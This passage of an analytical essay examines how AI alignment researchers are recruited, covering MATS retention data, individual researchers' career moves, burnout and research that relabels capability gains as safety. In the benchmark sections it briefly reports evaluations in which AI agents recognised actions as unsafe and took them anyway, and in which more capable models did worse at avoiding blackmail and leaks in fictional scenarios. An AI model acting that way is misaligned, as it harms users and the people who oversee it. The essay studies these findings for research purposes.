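| 2024 survey | 72 respondents, 46% of those asked | 78% | 36% |
| 2025 survey | 123 respondents | Unclear | At most about 28% |
| Summer 2026 advertisement | Alumni | About 80% | Method not given |
| Autumn 2026 advertisement | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% | Method not given |
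| Winter 2027 page | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% | Method not given |

The 72 respondents were 46% of those asked, so MATS surveyed about 157 people. Of the respondents, 78%, or 56 people, were working in alignment, which is 36% of everyone surveyed. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because some people don't answer surveys when they are busy doing alignment research. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in the field, the overall share would be 57%. If all of them worked in it, the share would be 90%.

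Alumni's current jobs may affect whether they answer the survey. Those with good safety jobs have pleasant news to share and may want to help MATS, while those who left for trading firms may feel that the survey isn't meant for them or may not want to explain why they left. The 78% also includes the 29% of respondents who were doing alignment research independently. Some probably had grants and serious projects, and others may have been looking for work. Without them, the share falls to 49% of respondents, and the lower bound falls to 22% of everyone asked.

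The 2025 survey is harder to use. MATS describes it as opt-in and skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. MATS had had 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 round, so even if all 123 respondents worked in safety, they would be only 28% of fellows. That figure is slightly too low if some of the 446 joined after the survey. Nearly a third of the 106 people analysed came from the latest cohort surveyed, and it is too early to tell which of them will stay.

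Its employment figures are also doubtful. In the text, between 50% and "80%+" of respondents in each cohort work at AI safety organisations. The table implies that 95% do overall, and that about 81% work at leading AI companies. People on a company's safety team could count in both groups, but it would be remarkable if four in five alumni worked at leading companies. Most people who took MATS's spring 2024 extension had wanted a job at such a company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone getting one. By December 2024, 22% of them were doing a PhD and 17% had not found a job.

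The figures in the advertisements may come from better data, since MATS could look alumni up online instead of waiting for them to reply, but it doesn't explain how it got the figures. The 80% covers only people who graduated before 2025, while the later 75% includes another year of graduates, so the lower number doesn't mean that more people are leaving. The field has also broadened. MATS once stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security", and its tracks include biosecurity. An alumnus who works on computer security can now count as a success without having stayed in alignment.

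All of these figures are snapshots, but measuring retention requires following the same people over time. MATS could publish the share of each cohort working in alignment one, three and five years after graduating, with a separate count of the people it can't find.

Even a perfect count would not show how many alumni the programme brought into the field. The 63 people on the 2026 waiting list would make a useful comparison, because at least one mentor wanted each of them. If 75% of the fellows and 60% of the waiting list were doing safety work in 2029, the difference of 15 percentage points would be a better estimate of the programme's effect than the full 75%. It would probably still be somewhat too high, since mentors preferred the people who got offers.

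The share of people who stay also depends on which group a programme counts from. About one in seven of the people BlueDot reached now work full-time in the field. The 75% figure for MATS is much higher, but it covers only the small group MATS selected. If 75% of its 2026 fellows stay, they will be 90 people, or 4% of those who applied. These figures don't show whether BlueDot's courses work better or worse than a fellowship.

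Alumni in the 2025 survey also reported what they had gained from MATS. Thirty-two mentioned greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. So MATS does seem to provide much of what recruiters promise when they present alignment as a career, at least to the people who answered. The survey doesn't show whether those who came for a career stayed longer than those who came because they were worried about AI.

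### Alumni who went to work on capabilities

One respondent to the 2024 survey, or 1.4%, was working on AI capabilities. Someone writing for MATS later reported, from its longer-term career data, that eight alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities. If about 75% of alumni work in safety, just over 9% work in capabilities, or around 40 of the 446 fellows. More people may have moved into capabilities since 2024, or MATS may now define capabilities work differently. The gap would also appear if people who went into capabilities work tended not to answer the survey.

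MATS's defenders argue that the programme would be worthwhile even if far more people left for capabilities work. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would fall from ten to seven.

Extra capabilities researchers could bring dangerous systems closer, so a ratio isn't quite the right measure. Suppose dangerous systems would otherwise arrive in ten years, and 5% more capabilities researchers speed this up by 5%. The safety field then has 9.5 years instead of ten, but 1,500 people instead of 1,000, so it can do about 14,300 researcher-years of work instead of 10,000. In this example, MATS would break even if only 50 of its 500 safety researchers did anything useful.

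MATS looks better still at a ratio of eight to one. Under the same assumptions, it would do more good than harm if just over one in eighty of its safety alumni did relevant research. The weak assumption is that safety alumni don't speed up capabilities themselves. Critics think much of what is called alignment research makes today's systems more useful without solving the problems that more powerful ones would pose. If every safety alumnus advanced capabilities as much as a capabilities researcher does, about one in nine would have to do relevant work for MATS to do as much good as harm. That still seems achievable, but the estimate assumes that people are interchangeable, and one outstanding engineer who joins a capabilities team could do more harm than average.

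The career framing probably makes such moves more likely, because the best-paid jobs for people with these skills are at the companies that build the most capable systems. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* was already worried that the programme's culture and selection favoured people who wanted to join those companies.

More recently, another critic argued that as MATS becomes a known route to prestigious jobs, it will face growing pressure from applicants who mainly want those jobs. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone speaking for MATS replied that fellows' technical ability had consistently increased, citing mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. The selection analysis doesn't support the claim about ratings, which averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts. Ability could still have gone up, since mentors might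 have raised their standards as fellows improved. But greater technical skill doesn't address the critic's worry about motives, because a very skilled fellow who doesn't care about safety has the best chance of a well-paid capabilities job.

### More applicants than mentors

MATS had 878 applicants for its seventh cohort and about 2,200 for its tenth, according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the Harvard interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and says academia has no shortage of students. Finding the framing that attracts the most young people may therefore matter less than it used to.

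John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS at the end of 2025. They told him that the main bottleneck was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need little supervision and can set their own direction. Organisations give more weight to having worked with someone, or hearing about them from a trusted colleague, than to publications or interviews. This may help explain why references from safety organisations were associated with success at MATS.

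The interviewees also expected that within two to five years AI would reduce demand for junior staff who mainly run experiments. Experienced engineers could spot and correct bad code from an AI system, while junior ones often accepted it. Organisations still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

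These are impressions from a small group, and Teichman doesn't present them as a quantitative study. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial way for employers to observe candidates. A reader who asked how well the previous report's predictions from 2024 had held up was told that nobody had formally checked. But the shortage of mentors is easy to believe, since MATS itself needed 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

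If the number of places is fixed, a more attractive advertisement changes who gets them without adding any researchers. Suppose a new message brings in 1,000 more applicants, of whom ten are better than the weakest people MATS now accepts. If MATS picks out five of the ten, they replace five weaker fellows. That could be well worth it, because research depends so much on its best people. But the other 995 newcomers, and the five people who lost their places, would get nothing for the several hours they spent applying.

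Field-builders should therefore care less about the number of applicants and more about whether a framing reaches people who could become independent quickly. A fellowship's career framing isn't designed for people who are already independent. A professor doesn't need a stipend or a résumé line, and would probably respond better to a well-defined problem with a grant attached, as UK AISI offered. A professor who takes on four students also creates four places, while another graduate adds to the competition for existing ones.

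Attracting juniors still has some value because some will become senior researchers, but how much depends on how long they take to train. If it takes five years to become a good supervisor, a student recruited in 2026 can help with the shortage of supervisors in 2031. The case for investing in that student is weak for someone who expects AI to transform research before then, and strong for someone who expects progress to take decades.

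Experienced people from outside research are already trying to enter the field, and many find no way in. In interviews with 18 such professionals, people described worry about catastrophe, a wish to use their experience and a sense of responsibility. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. One applicant for a post managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months. One organisation received 670 applications for a single vacancy. For this group, at least, the appeal to moral duty already seems to have worked, and improving it would mostly increase the number of people competing for posts. However, the interviewers found most of these professionals through an earlier article on hiring, so people with frustrating experiences were more likely to come forward.

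### Burnout and leaving

In a survey of around 80 people who worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. These numbers are high, but the respondents chose to take part and not all of them worked on AI. The survey also didn't compare them with people in other demanding jobs, such as PhD students and start-up staff, who might give similar answers.

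Framing alignment work as a moral duty is a plausible cause of burnout. People who believe their work reduces the chance of extinction always have a reason to do more of it, and resting can feel irresponsible. An experienced programme manager in the field gave this explanation for burnout among people who weren't working especially long hours. One resident on a summer programme in Berkeley arrived fairly sure of making a major life change to work in AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. The resident's friends, housemates and colleagues all worked on AI, so there was nowhere to get away from it.

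That account reflects the workplace as much as people's reasons for joining. Those who joined because they liked the problems also hear colleagues talk about catastrophe, so the framing that first attracted them may make little difference after a few months. The residents also complained of unclear expectations and senior colleagues who didn't follow through, which would wear people down in any field. Others point to short contracts and the need to keep applying for the next fellowship or grant. If that is the main cause, the career framing is partly to blame, because it led people to expect a career when only a series of temporary posts was available.

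This kind of disappointment made workers in Deserranno's study more likely to quit. Some MATS extension fellows were in a similar position at the end of 2024. They had hoped for jobs at leading AI companies and were still looking, although most of them may have found work since.

The three framings predict that people will leave for different reasons. Those who joined out of duty should struggle most with rest and guilt, and leave when they are exhausted or stop believing that the work helps. Those who joined for the research problems should leave when they can no longer choose which ones they work on, and those who joined for a career should leave when they find a better one. Nobody has tested these predictions on alignment researchers, because burnout surveys don't record why people joined, and alumni counts don't record why they left.

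MATS could test this cheaply. After making offers, it could privately ask each new cohort how much the research problems, the danger from AI and the career prospects had mattered in their decision to apply. A year later it could ask about sleep, workload and plans to leave, then track where people worked for several more years. With 120 fellows a round, it would need several rounds to detect anything but a large difference. If fellows motivated by duty burned out more often than others only under certain mentors, better management would help more than different advertising.

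## Accounts by researchers who changed course

Application forms and alumni counts contain little about motives, but some researchers have published their reasons for moving. Two did so before starting their new jobs, so they had little time to forget or revise their reasons. But few people tell colleagues that they moved for the money, and both researchers' readers included old and new colleagues.

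### A theorist who declined for fifteen years

In *OpenAI!*, published in June 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, explained why he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on AI safety. He had known since about 2005 of Yudkowsky's calls for people to drop everything and work on AI risk, but had kept his distance from the subject. He didn't see what he could do about the danger at the time, even if it was huge, and thought that anything people tried so early would probably be useless or harmful. The appeal to duty hadn't persuaded him, and more argument about the size of the danger wouldn't have helped.

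In 2022, readers of his blog asked what would induce him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he felt he had an unusual angle. Money, he said, was not the main consideration. He added that he had "an absolutely terrible track record" of working on things because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

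Aaronson had to give up very little. He could work mostly from home in Texas, spend 30% of his time on his quantum research centre and his students, and go back to full-time teaching after a year. He also accepted the offer before choosing a research question. Shortly before he started, he was still considering several, such as how a system can learn in an environment where one mistake is fatal, or how a weaker agent can check the behaviour of a stronger one.

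He had come to believe that such questions could be answered. Paul Christiano, a former student of his, had helped lay the foundations of a mathematical theory. More importantly, researchers could now test their ideas on real systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. These systems also made worrying about more powerful AI seem to him "more like prudence than like science fiction". The problem became more tractable and the danger more believable at the same time, and readers can't separate the two from his account.

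The subject's standing also mattered to Aaronson. When critics accused him of waiting until it was respectable, he agreed that he had. He said he could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades against opposition from mainstream science, though he admitted that this argument might be self-serving. A recruiter who heard only that he didn't care much about money could easily have missed this career consideration.

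Aaronson stayed longer than he had planned. In January 2024 he told The Texas Orator (2024) that he was on leave for "a couple of years". But his move into alignment was only partial. In a lecture five months into the job, he still called himself "a quantum computing person" (Aaronson, 2022). His best-known project at OpenAI was a hidden statistical watermark for text written by a language model. The watermark counts as AI safety work because it helps people detect misuse, but it doesn't help make a system pursue what its designers intend.

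### Freedom to publish

In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail, explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic. Getting approval to publish had become much harder, and he said he had managed to write his recent papers only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He thinks research on security flaws should be open by default, and he no longer felt able to do the work he considered most important.

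He considered three options: Anthropic, a new security non-profit that several funders were interested in, and, more briefly, a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of powerful models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at supervising it. Finally, the decision was easy to reverse, because he could leave after two months if the job turned out badly, whereas he would have felt obliged to give a non-profit or a university at least two or three years.

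Extinction plays little part in Carlini's account. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, although he thought everyone should be very uncertain about this. He does appeal to duty, arguing that people privileged enough to leave a good job over a matter like this have a responsibility to do so. But the duty he describes is to do useful security research, which he was already doing.

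Carlini therefore changed his employer much more than his research topic. A count of researchers joining safety-focused companies would include him, but he did not need to be persuaded by any framing of alignment. His case fits the survey in which abler life scientists wanted more money to give up publishing. It also suggests that employers can recruit such people only if their promises are believable. He spent over twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and acknowledged that he had received assurances that others might not get.

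He committed for only a year. In 2026, Willison noted reports of him meeting US Commerce Department officials alongside senior Anthropic staff, which suggests that he stayed on. Aaronson also took a one-year post and extended it. Two cases prove little, but a short trial with the option to return may do more than a better argument to help established researchers switch.

### Duty with a plan, and a career without one

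Fear played a much larger part in Yoshua Bengio's change of direction. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop deep learning, and had long thought human-level AI was far off until ChatGPT changed his mind. He has said publicly that he worries for his children and grandchild, and he turned his research towards safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

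Bengio's example is good evidence that moral concern can redirect a leading researcher, but he was unusually free to act on it. He could raise money, hire staff and choose the agenda himself, so he didn't need a job offer and never had to ask, as Aaronson had, what anyone could do about the danger. A doctoral student who is equally frightened doesn't have those options.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) describes leaving theoretical physics mostly to find a field with more chances for young people. Yao joined Anthropic, then resigned in September 2025 to join Google DeepMind. This isn't an account of choosing alignment, but it is relevant to recruitment because a wish for better prospects gives a young physicist no particular reason to prefer safety research to capabilities research. Recruiters who rely on the career framing will therefore attract some people who would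 be content with either.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at the leading American AI companies made their own appeal to duty in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that calls on the government to slow the automation of AI development. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* puts the number of signatories at 1,300 and names two non-profits that helped to organise the letter. It also alleges that effective altruists used the letter as part of a planned campaign for influence. Much of its evidence is shared funders, past jobs and political donations, which are weak evidence of such a campaign and no evidence that the signatories were insincere.

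The number is more than twice McAleese's estimate of all technical safety staff in 2025. Even allowing for growth since then and for signatories who weren't researchers, concern at these companies evidently extends well beyond their safety teams.

But the signatories were asking the government to act, and they could sign the letter and keep training models. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders accept the first step of the duty framing, which is that the danger is real, but it is very little evidence about whether they would change what they work on.

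### A resignation

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, before he moved to safety research. He left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and found its efforts earnest, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Common Dreams. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he made the move to safety research a week before he resigned, and that it didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

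On 8 September he announced that he had quit, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He told TIME, in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had led him to quit. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. The Hugging Face attack had made it seem plausible to him that AI systems could escape human control.

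*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Hindustan Times profile, describes how its subject spent his young adulthood among London's "rationalists", a community in which AI risk is a familiar topic. He then helped build AI for three years, so argument alone probably hadn't been enough to change his course. He told TIME that it takes time to absorb emotionally the idea that everything might go wrong.

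Coxon and Aaronson had both probably known the arguments for years, and both acted after AI systems did something new. Aaronson concluded from the new systems that alignment researchers could now make progress, while Coxon concluded that companies were going too fast for that progress to be enough. This difference may explain why Aaronson went into safety research and Coxon left it.

Coxon's decision also cost him equity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, a sacrifice like this should make observers more confident of a person's motives. Some critics still called the resignation part of a coordinated plan to get regulations that favour the biggest companies. He still held shares in OpenAI.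 By November, the blogger Zvi had reported in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

### Where alarm leads

A reader convinced by Coxon's thread would have more reason to campaign for slower AI development than to study reward design. In the version published in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report, he ends by urging researchers at AI companies to consider using the moment to demand different conditions. He also argued that anyone trying to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. He thought it would be better for companies and countries to agree on a slower pace, perhaps with a temporary ban on making models more capable.

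Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Jacob Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. He told TIME that he hoped to help people understand what the future will look like, as the AI Futures Project does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI with a warning of his own, started that organisation. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Coxon was due to testify in October to city councillors considering a set of AI bills. The following month, the "Get Involved" section of Zvi's newsletter suggested becoming a congressional staffer and protesting at Anthropic.

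Alarm about AI can also lead people to change companies or join one. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) lists Coxon and nine others who resigned with warnings. One is Leike, who had recruited Aaronson to OpenAI and later went to do safety work at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith describes joining the company to help design the character of its models. Leike and Carlsmith were already working on the risks of AI, so their moves added no one to the field.

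Most worried employees seem to stay where they are. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Coxon he was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. NDTV quotes him as adding that the risk from present models is low and that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon told TIME that the many colleagues he had discussed his decision with broadly agreed about the risks, but had accepted that the race would happen anyway and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

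Some people may respond to alarm by working harder on capabilities. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some keep building partly to secure their own future by earning as much as possible now, in case AI leaves everyone else in a "permanent underclass".

Sun also thought that "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, and that it discouraged impressionable young people from working on safety. Technical safety research seemed less affected to her, partly because AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm themselves. If she is right, a young researcher risks less status by joining an interpretability team than by calling for a slowdown, even if the same fear motivates both. These are one reporter's impressions from before the letter and the resignation, which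 may have changed how people in the industry see the label.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published figures on whether more researchers applied to alignment programmes after Coxon resigned. A rise would be hard to attribute to his resignation, because the Hugging Face attack, the letter and the pauses in training at OpenAI all happened within about two months of it.

### Why the famous cases mislead

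Aaronson's account shows that a researcher can join the field without first feeling a moral obligation. It can't show how many others would take the same route, because theorists who got a similar email and deleted it had no reason to write about it.

Publicity makes this worse because it favours accounts based on moral duty. People who resign over the risk of extinction want the public to know, and journalists want to report it, while people who join a safety team for interesting research and good pay have little to announce. Nikitas's list of ten public resignations covers several years and is incomplete, but it still amounts to fewer than one resignation for every hundred signatures on the July letter.

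A warning's fame depended on more than its content. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same at least four times since 2023. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks Coxon's post spread because the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical results had already made the public uneasy. People in the AI safety community, whom Coxon had asked for advice, also amplified it. The post's more than 115 million views reflect how ready the public was to be alarmed, and hardly any of those viewers could have taken up alignment research.

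## Effects of the framing on the research and on trust

The reason a recruiter gives for joining could still matter years later. People who came for interesting problems or publications may choose research that has little to do with severe risk. Some may take what they learn into capabilities research. Others may feel deceived when they learn the recruiter's real reason for approaching them. There is evidence on how easily people mistake capability gains for safety progress, but nobody seems to have checked whether any of these outcomes depends on the reason the recruiter gave.

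### Relabelled research

Hobbhahn found that many academics wanted to relabel their current topic as safety work. Relabelling is hard to detect because more capable models often do better on safety tests even without any safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often this happens. They use the term for presenting work as safety research when it improves a model's safety no more than it improves everything else.

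They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one capabilities score, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. Then they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

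The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation is therefore hard to distinguish from one more test of general ability. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
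|---|---:|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 78% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Resisting harmful requests disguised by another AI (TAP) | −43% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −67% |
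| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

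Benchmarks that test what a model knows can give very different results from those that test what it does. Larger models were better at recognising ethical considerations but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in systems that carry out tasks on their own. In several of the 40 benchmarks it covers, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A researcher could therefore publish steady improvements in recognition without making any agent behave better.

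Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A well-calibrated model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, which is perfect calibration, while another answers 90% correctly but is overconfident, always stating 99%. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness, and lower scores are better. The overconfident model scores better, at about 0.10 against 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 20% when they measured calibration error alone.

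None of this shows that people who joined for the research problems relabel more than people who joined out of duty. One of the paper's examples points the other way, suggesting that caring about catastrophe doesn't protect researchers from choosing a measure that mostly rewards capability. Ren and colleagues say that scalable oversight, or supervising AI whose work people can't fully check, has been popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but has attracted few other AI researchers. Two datasets used in that research, QuALITY and GPQA, are near the top of the table. By contrast, resistance to tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images, a standard academic topic, had a correlation of −42% with general accuracy.

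Scalable oversight researchers can reasonably argue that the correlation across models doesn't matter when they keep the model the same and test whether a new way of supervising it gets better answers. Ren and colleagues reply that norms like keeping the model the same are weak. Once a benchmark becomes popular, people start comparing different models on it and improve their scores by making the models more capable.

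Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens because people assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, because companies want to look responsible, and because researchers describe their work as safety to win grants. The career framing probably makes the last of these worse, since it ties money and status to the safety label. But Ren and colleagues don't measure how common any of the three is.

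*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the paper, and a reader objected that newer models tend to have both more ability and more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causation and depend on which models are included, but defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models improve.

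The summary recommends looking for training techniques that make safety improve along with capability. If researchers found one and every developer adopted it, later models would do better on both, and the safety benchmark would start to look like a capability benchmark even though the safety research had succeeded. The correlations are therefore more useful for choosing what to work on next than for accusing anyone of relabelling past work.

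Later research gives further reason for caution about any single number. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's behaviour and decides whether the behaviour was unsafe. When Wang and colleagues gave safe and unsafe records equal weight, accuracy correlated 71% with scores on a broad knowledge test. When they counted only the safe records, the correlation was 16%. Someone could therefore choose whichever figure supported their view of whether R-Judge measures capability.

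A program that always answered "unsafe", without judging anything, would get a headline score of 0.69 on the benchmark, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang and colleagues found what looked like a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks among their first seven models, but it disappeared when they had eighteen. Their study is exploratory and they ran each model only once per benchmark, so the correlations they report may not hold up either.

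Measuring whether a researcher's work reduces severe risk is even harder. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and reports that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate that ignores how bad each failure is. A researcher who needs a publishable result can improve such a score by fixing many trivial failures without fixing a disastrous one.

### Judging the work or the motive

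If recruits may drift towards publishable problems, one response is to recruit only people who care about the danger. Another is to ignore motives and look at what people produce.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, proposes making safety a respected academic field with concrete problems and peer-reviewed papers. One commenter agreed with the goal but warned that if a funder endows a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence, the university will probably take the money, let its professors do what they would have done anyway, and add the phrase to press releases and CVs. A funder that pays for a particular project instead can judge that project on its merits.

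Another commenter thought the incentive to publish would distort even sincere work, leading academics to study current systems because they can get results from them and to pick subproblems they can solve quickly. The post's author conceded that some of this would happen but thought the field would still be better off than it was then, when researchers could hardly measure their progress. A third commenter worried that simplified problems might lead newcomers to think alignment is easier than it is.

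In a separate discussion of academic safety research, a reader reported spending about two hours on papers and websites. The reader could summarise the work fairly quickly but struggled to find out why the researchers were doing it. Someone replied that some research whose authors see no connection to existential risk is more relevant to that risk than research motivated by it. They argued that the field should therefore judge work by its technical content, especially if it wants to fund many more people. Another participant thought authors should still have to explain why their work matters for safety.

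Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish whether a project counts as AI safety from whether it is valuable, two questions that this discussion conflates. On the view they start from, a project's aim determines whether it counts as AI safety, but people should still judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. Sincerity doesn't guarantee that a project is useful, and an insincere project can be valuable even if it doesn't count as safety research.

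It seems clearly right to judge finished work by its content. A proof or training method works equally well whatever its author felt about extinction. Motives matter more for predicting what a researcher will do next. Two researchers might both improve the truthfulness of language models until newer models solve their benchmark. One then studies whether models honestly report what they have worked out, because dishonest reporting is still a danger, while the other turns to a harder set of factual questions because that is the natural next paper. A panel that read only their original proposals could not have predicted this difference. It might have done better by asking each researcher what result would make them drop the topic.

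Recruiting researchers by appealing to moral duty could lead to more relevant questions, but strong moral motives can also make the research less reliable. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Safety researchers have built their own system for training, funding and publishing, which lets them keep up with new models. But if they skip careful write-ups and outside review, other people have less chance to find their mistakes.

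### Recruits who speed up AI

The strongest objection to recruiting at all is that it might make dangerous AI arrive sooner. For this reason to make recruitment harmful overall, recruitment must bring in people or skills that AI development would otherwise have lacked, and some of that talent must end up advancing capabilities. Faster progress must also increase the risk, for example by leaving less time for safety research, and this harm must outweigh the good done by the recruits who work on safety.

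The objection is weaker against recruiting experienced machine-learning researchers than against training large numbers of newcomers. If an established capabilities researcher spends two years on alignment and then goes back, capabilities research has lost two years of that person's work, and it gains only if the researcher returns with better skills or ideas. But if a physicist recruited to alignment would otherwise have stayed in physics, any capabilities work they do is extra.

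Another defence of recruitment also relies on the safety field being small. It assumes that each doubling of effort in a field produces the same amount of progress. Suppose 20,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. Moving 100 people from capabilities to safety increases safety effort by 10% and reduces capabilities effort by only 0.5%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the extra safety work. MATS estimates that it loses one graduate to capabilities for every eight in safety, and on this assumption that loss would do little damage.

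That conclusion changes if a small group is responsible for most progress in capabilities. In the forum discussion where this argument appeared, another participant guessed that fewer than 1,000 people, at a few companies and top universities, were advancing general capabilities. If so, 100 recruits who joined that group would increase its effort by at least 10%, as much as 100 recruits would increase the effort on safety. The harm therefore depends on which capabilities jobs people take as well as how many take them. A fellowship whose mentors work at the leading companies gives its graduates unusually good access to the jobs where they could do the most harm.

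Safety research can also speed up AI without anyone changing jobs. Training a model on human preferences can make it less likely to do what users don't want, but people also prefer clever answers, so the same training can make it more capable and useful. Some academic researchers therefore want every safety paper to show that its method improves safety without advancing general capabilities. Critics reply that a strict version of this rule would exclude realistic approaches, including much work on human feedback and robustness, and would delay AI only slightly. They add that smarter systems make fewer accidental errors, such as crashing a car.

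Ren and colleagues accept the point about accidents but note that more capable systems could do more harm in the wrong hands. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are more vulnerable to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. Among the 21 models for which Wang and colleagues had data, more capable models did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44%. If these results hold up, researchers can't count on capability gains to make models safer.

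The objection can also be applied too broadly. Companies are more likely to release systems that look safe, so even pure safety research could speed up the industry. Publicity has a similar effect. A commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a forum thread, imagines safety researchers making too little progress on interpretability and oversight while drawing more talent into capabilities. But people who hear about the dangers of AI also learn that it is powerful, so anyone who treated every such effect as decisive would have to stop warning people.

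Better measurement would settle more than further argument. Researchers comparing MATS fellows with people on the program's waiting list could also count the years each group spent working on capabilities and outside AI. To assess the research itself, an experimenter could apply a safety method to an existing model and measure the change in its scores on safety and capability benchmarks. Suppose the method raises the safety score by ten points and the capability score by one, and that models which gain one point of capability normally gain half a point of safety. Then nine and a half of the ten points are progress beyond what the capability gain would normally bring.

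Nobody has measured whether the framing affects how many recruits leave for capabilities work. The puzzle framing has the same weakness as the career framing, because capabilities research also has many interesting problems. Worry about catastrophe doesn't reliably keep people out of capabilities research either, as Coxon's colleagues showed by staying.

### Leaving out the catastrophe

Many recruiters became interested in alignment because they fear a catastrophe, but have learned that mentioning it puts researchers off. One of the readings that did best in Gates and Burns's test barely mentioned alignment. In the discussion that followed, one commenter concluded that researchers objected to the arguments themselves rather than to how they were presented.

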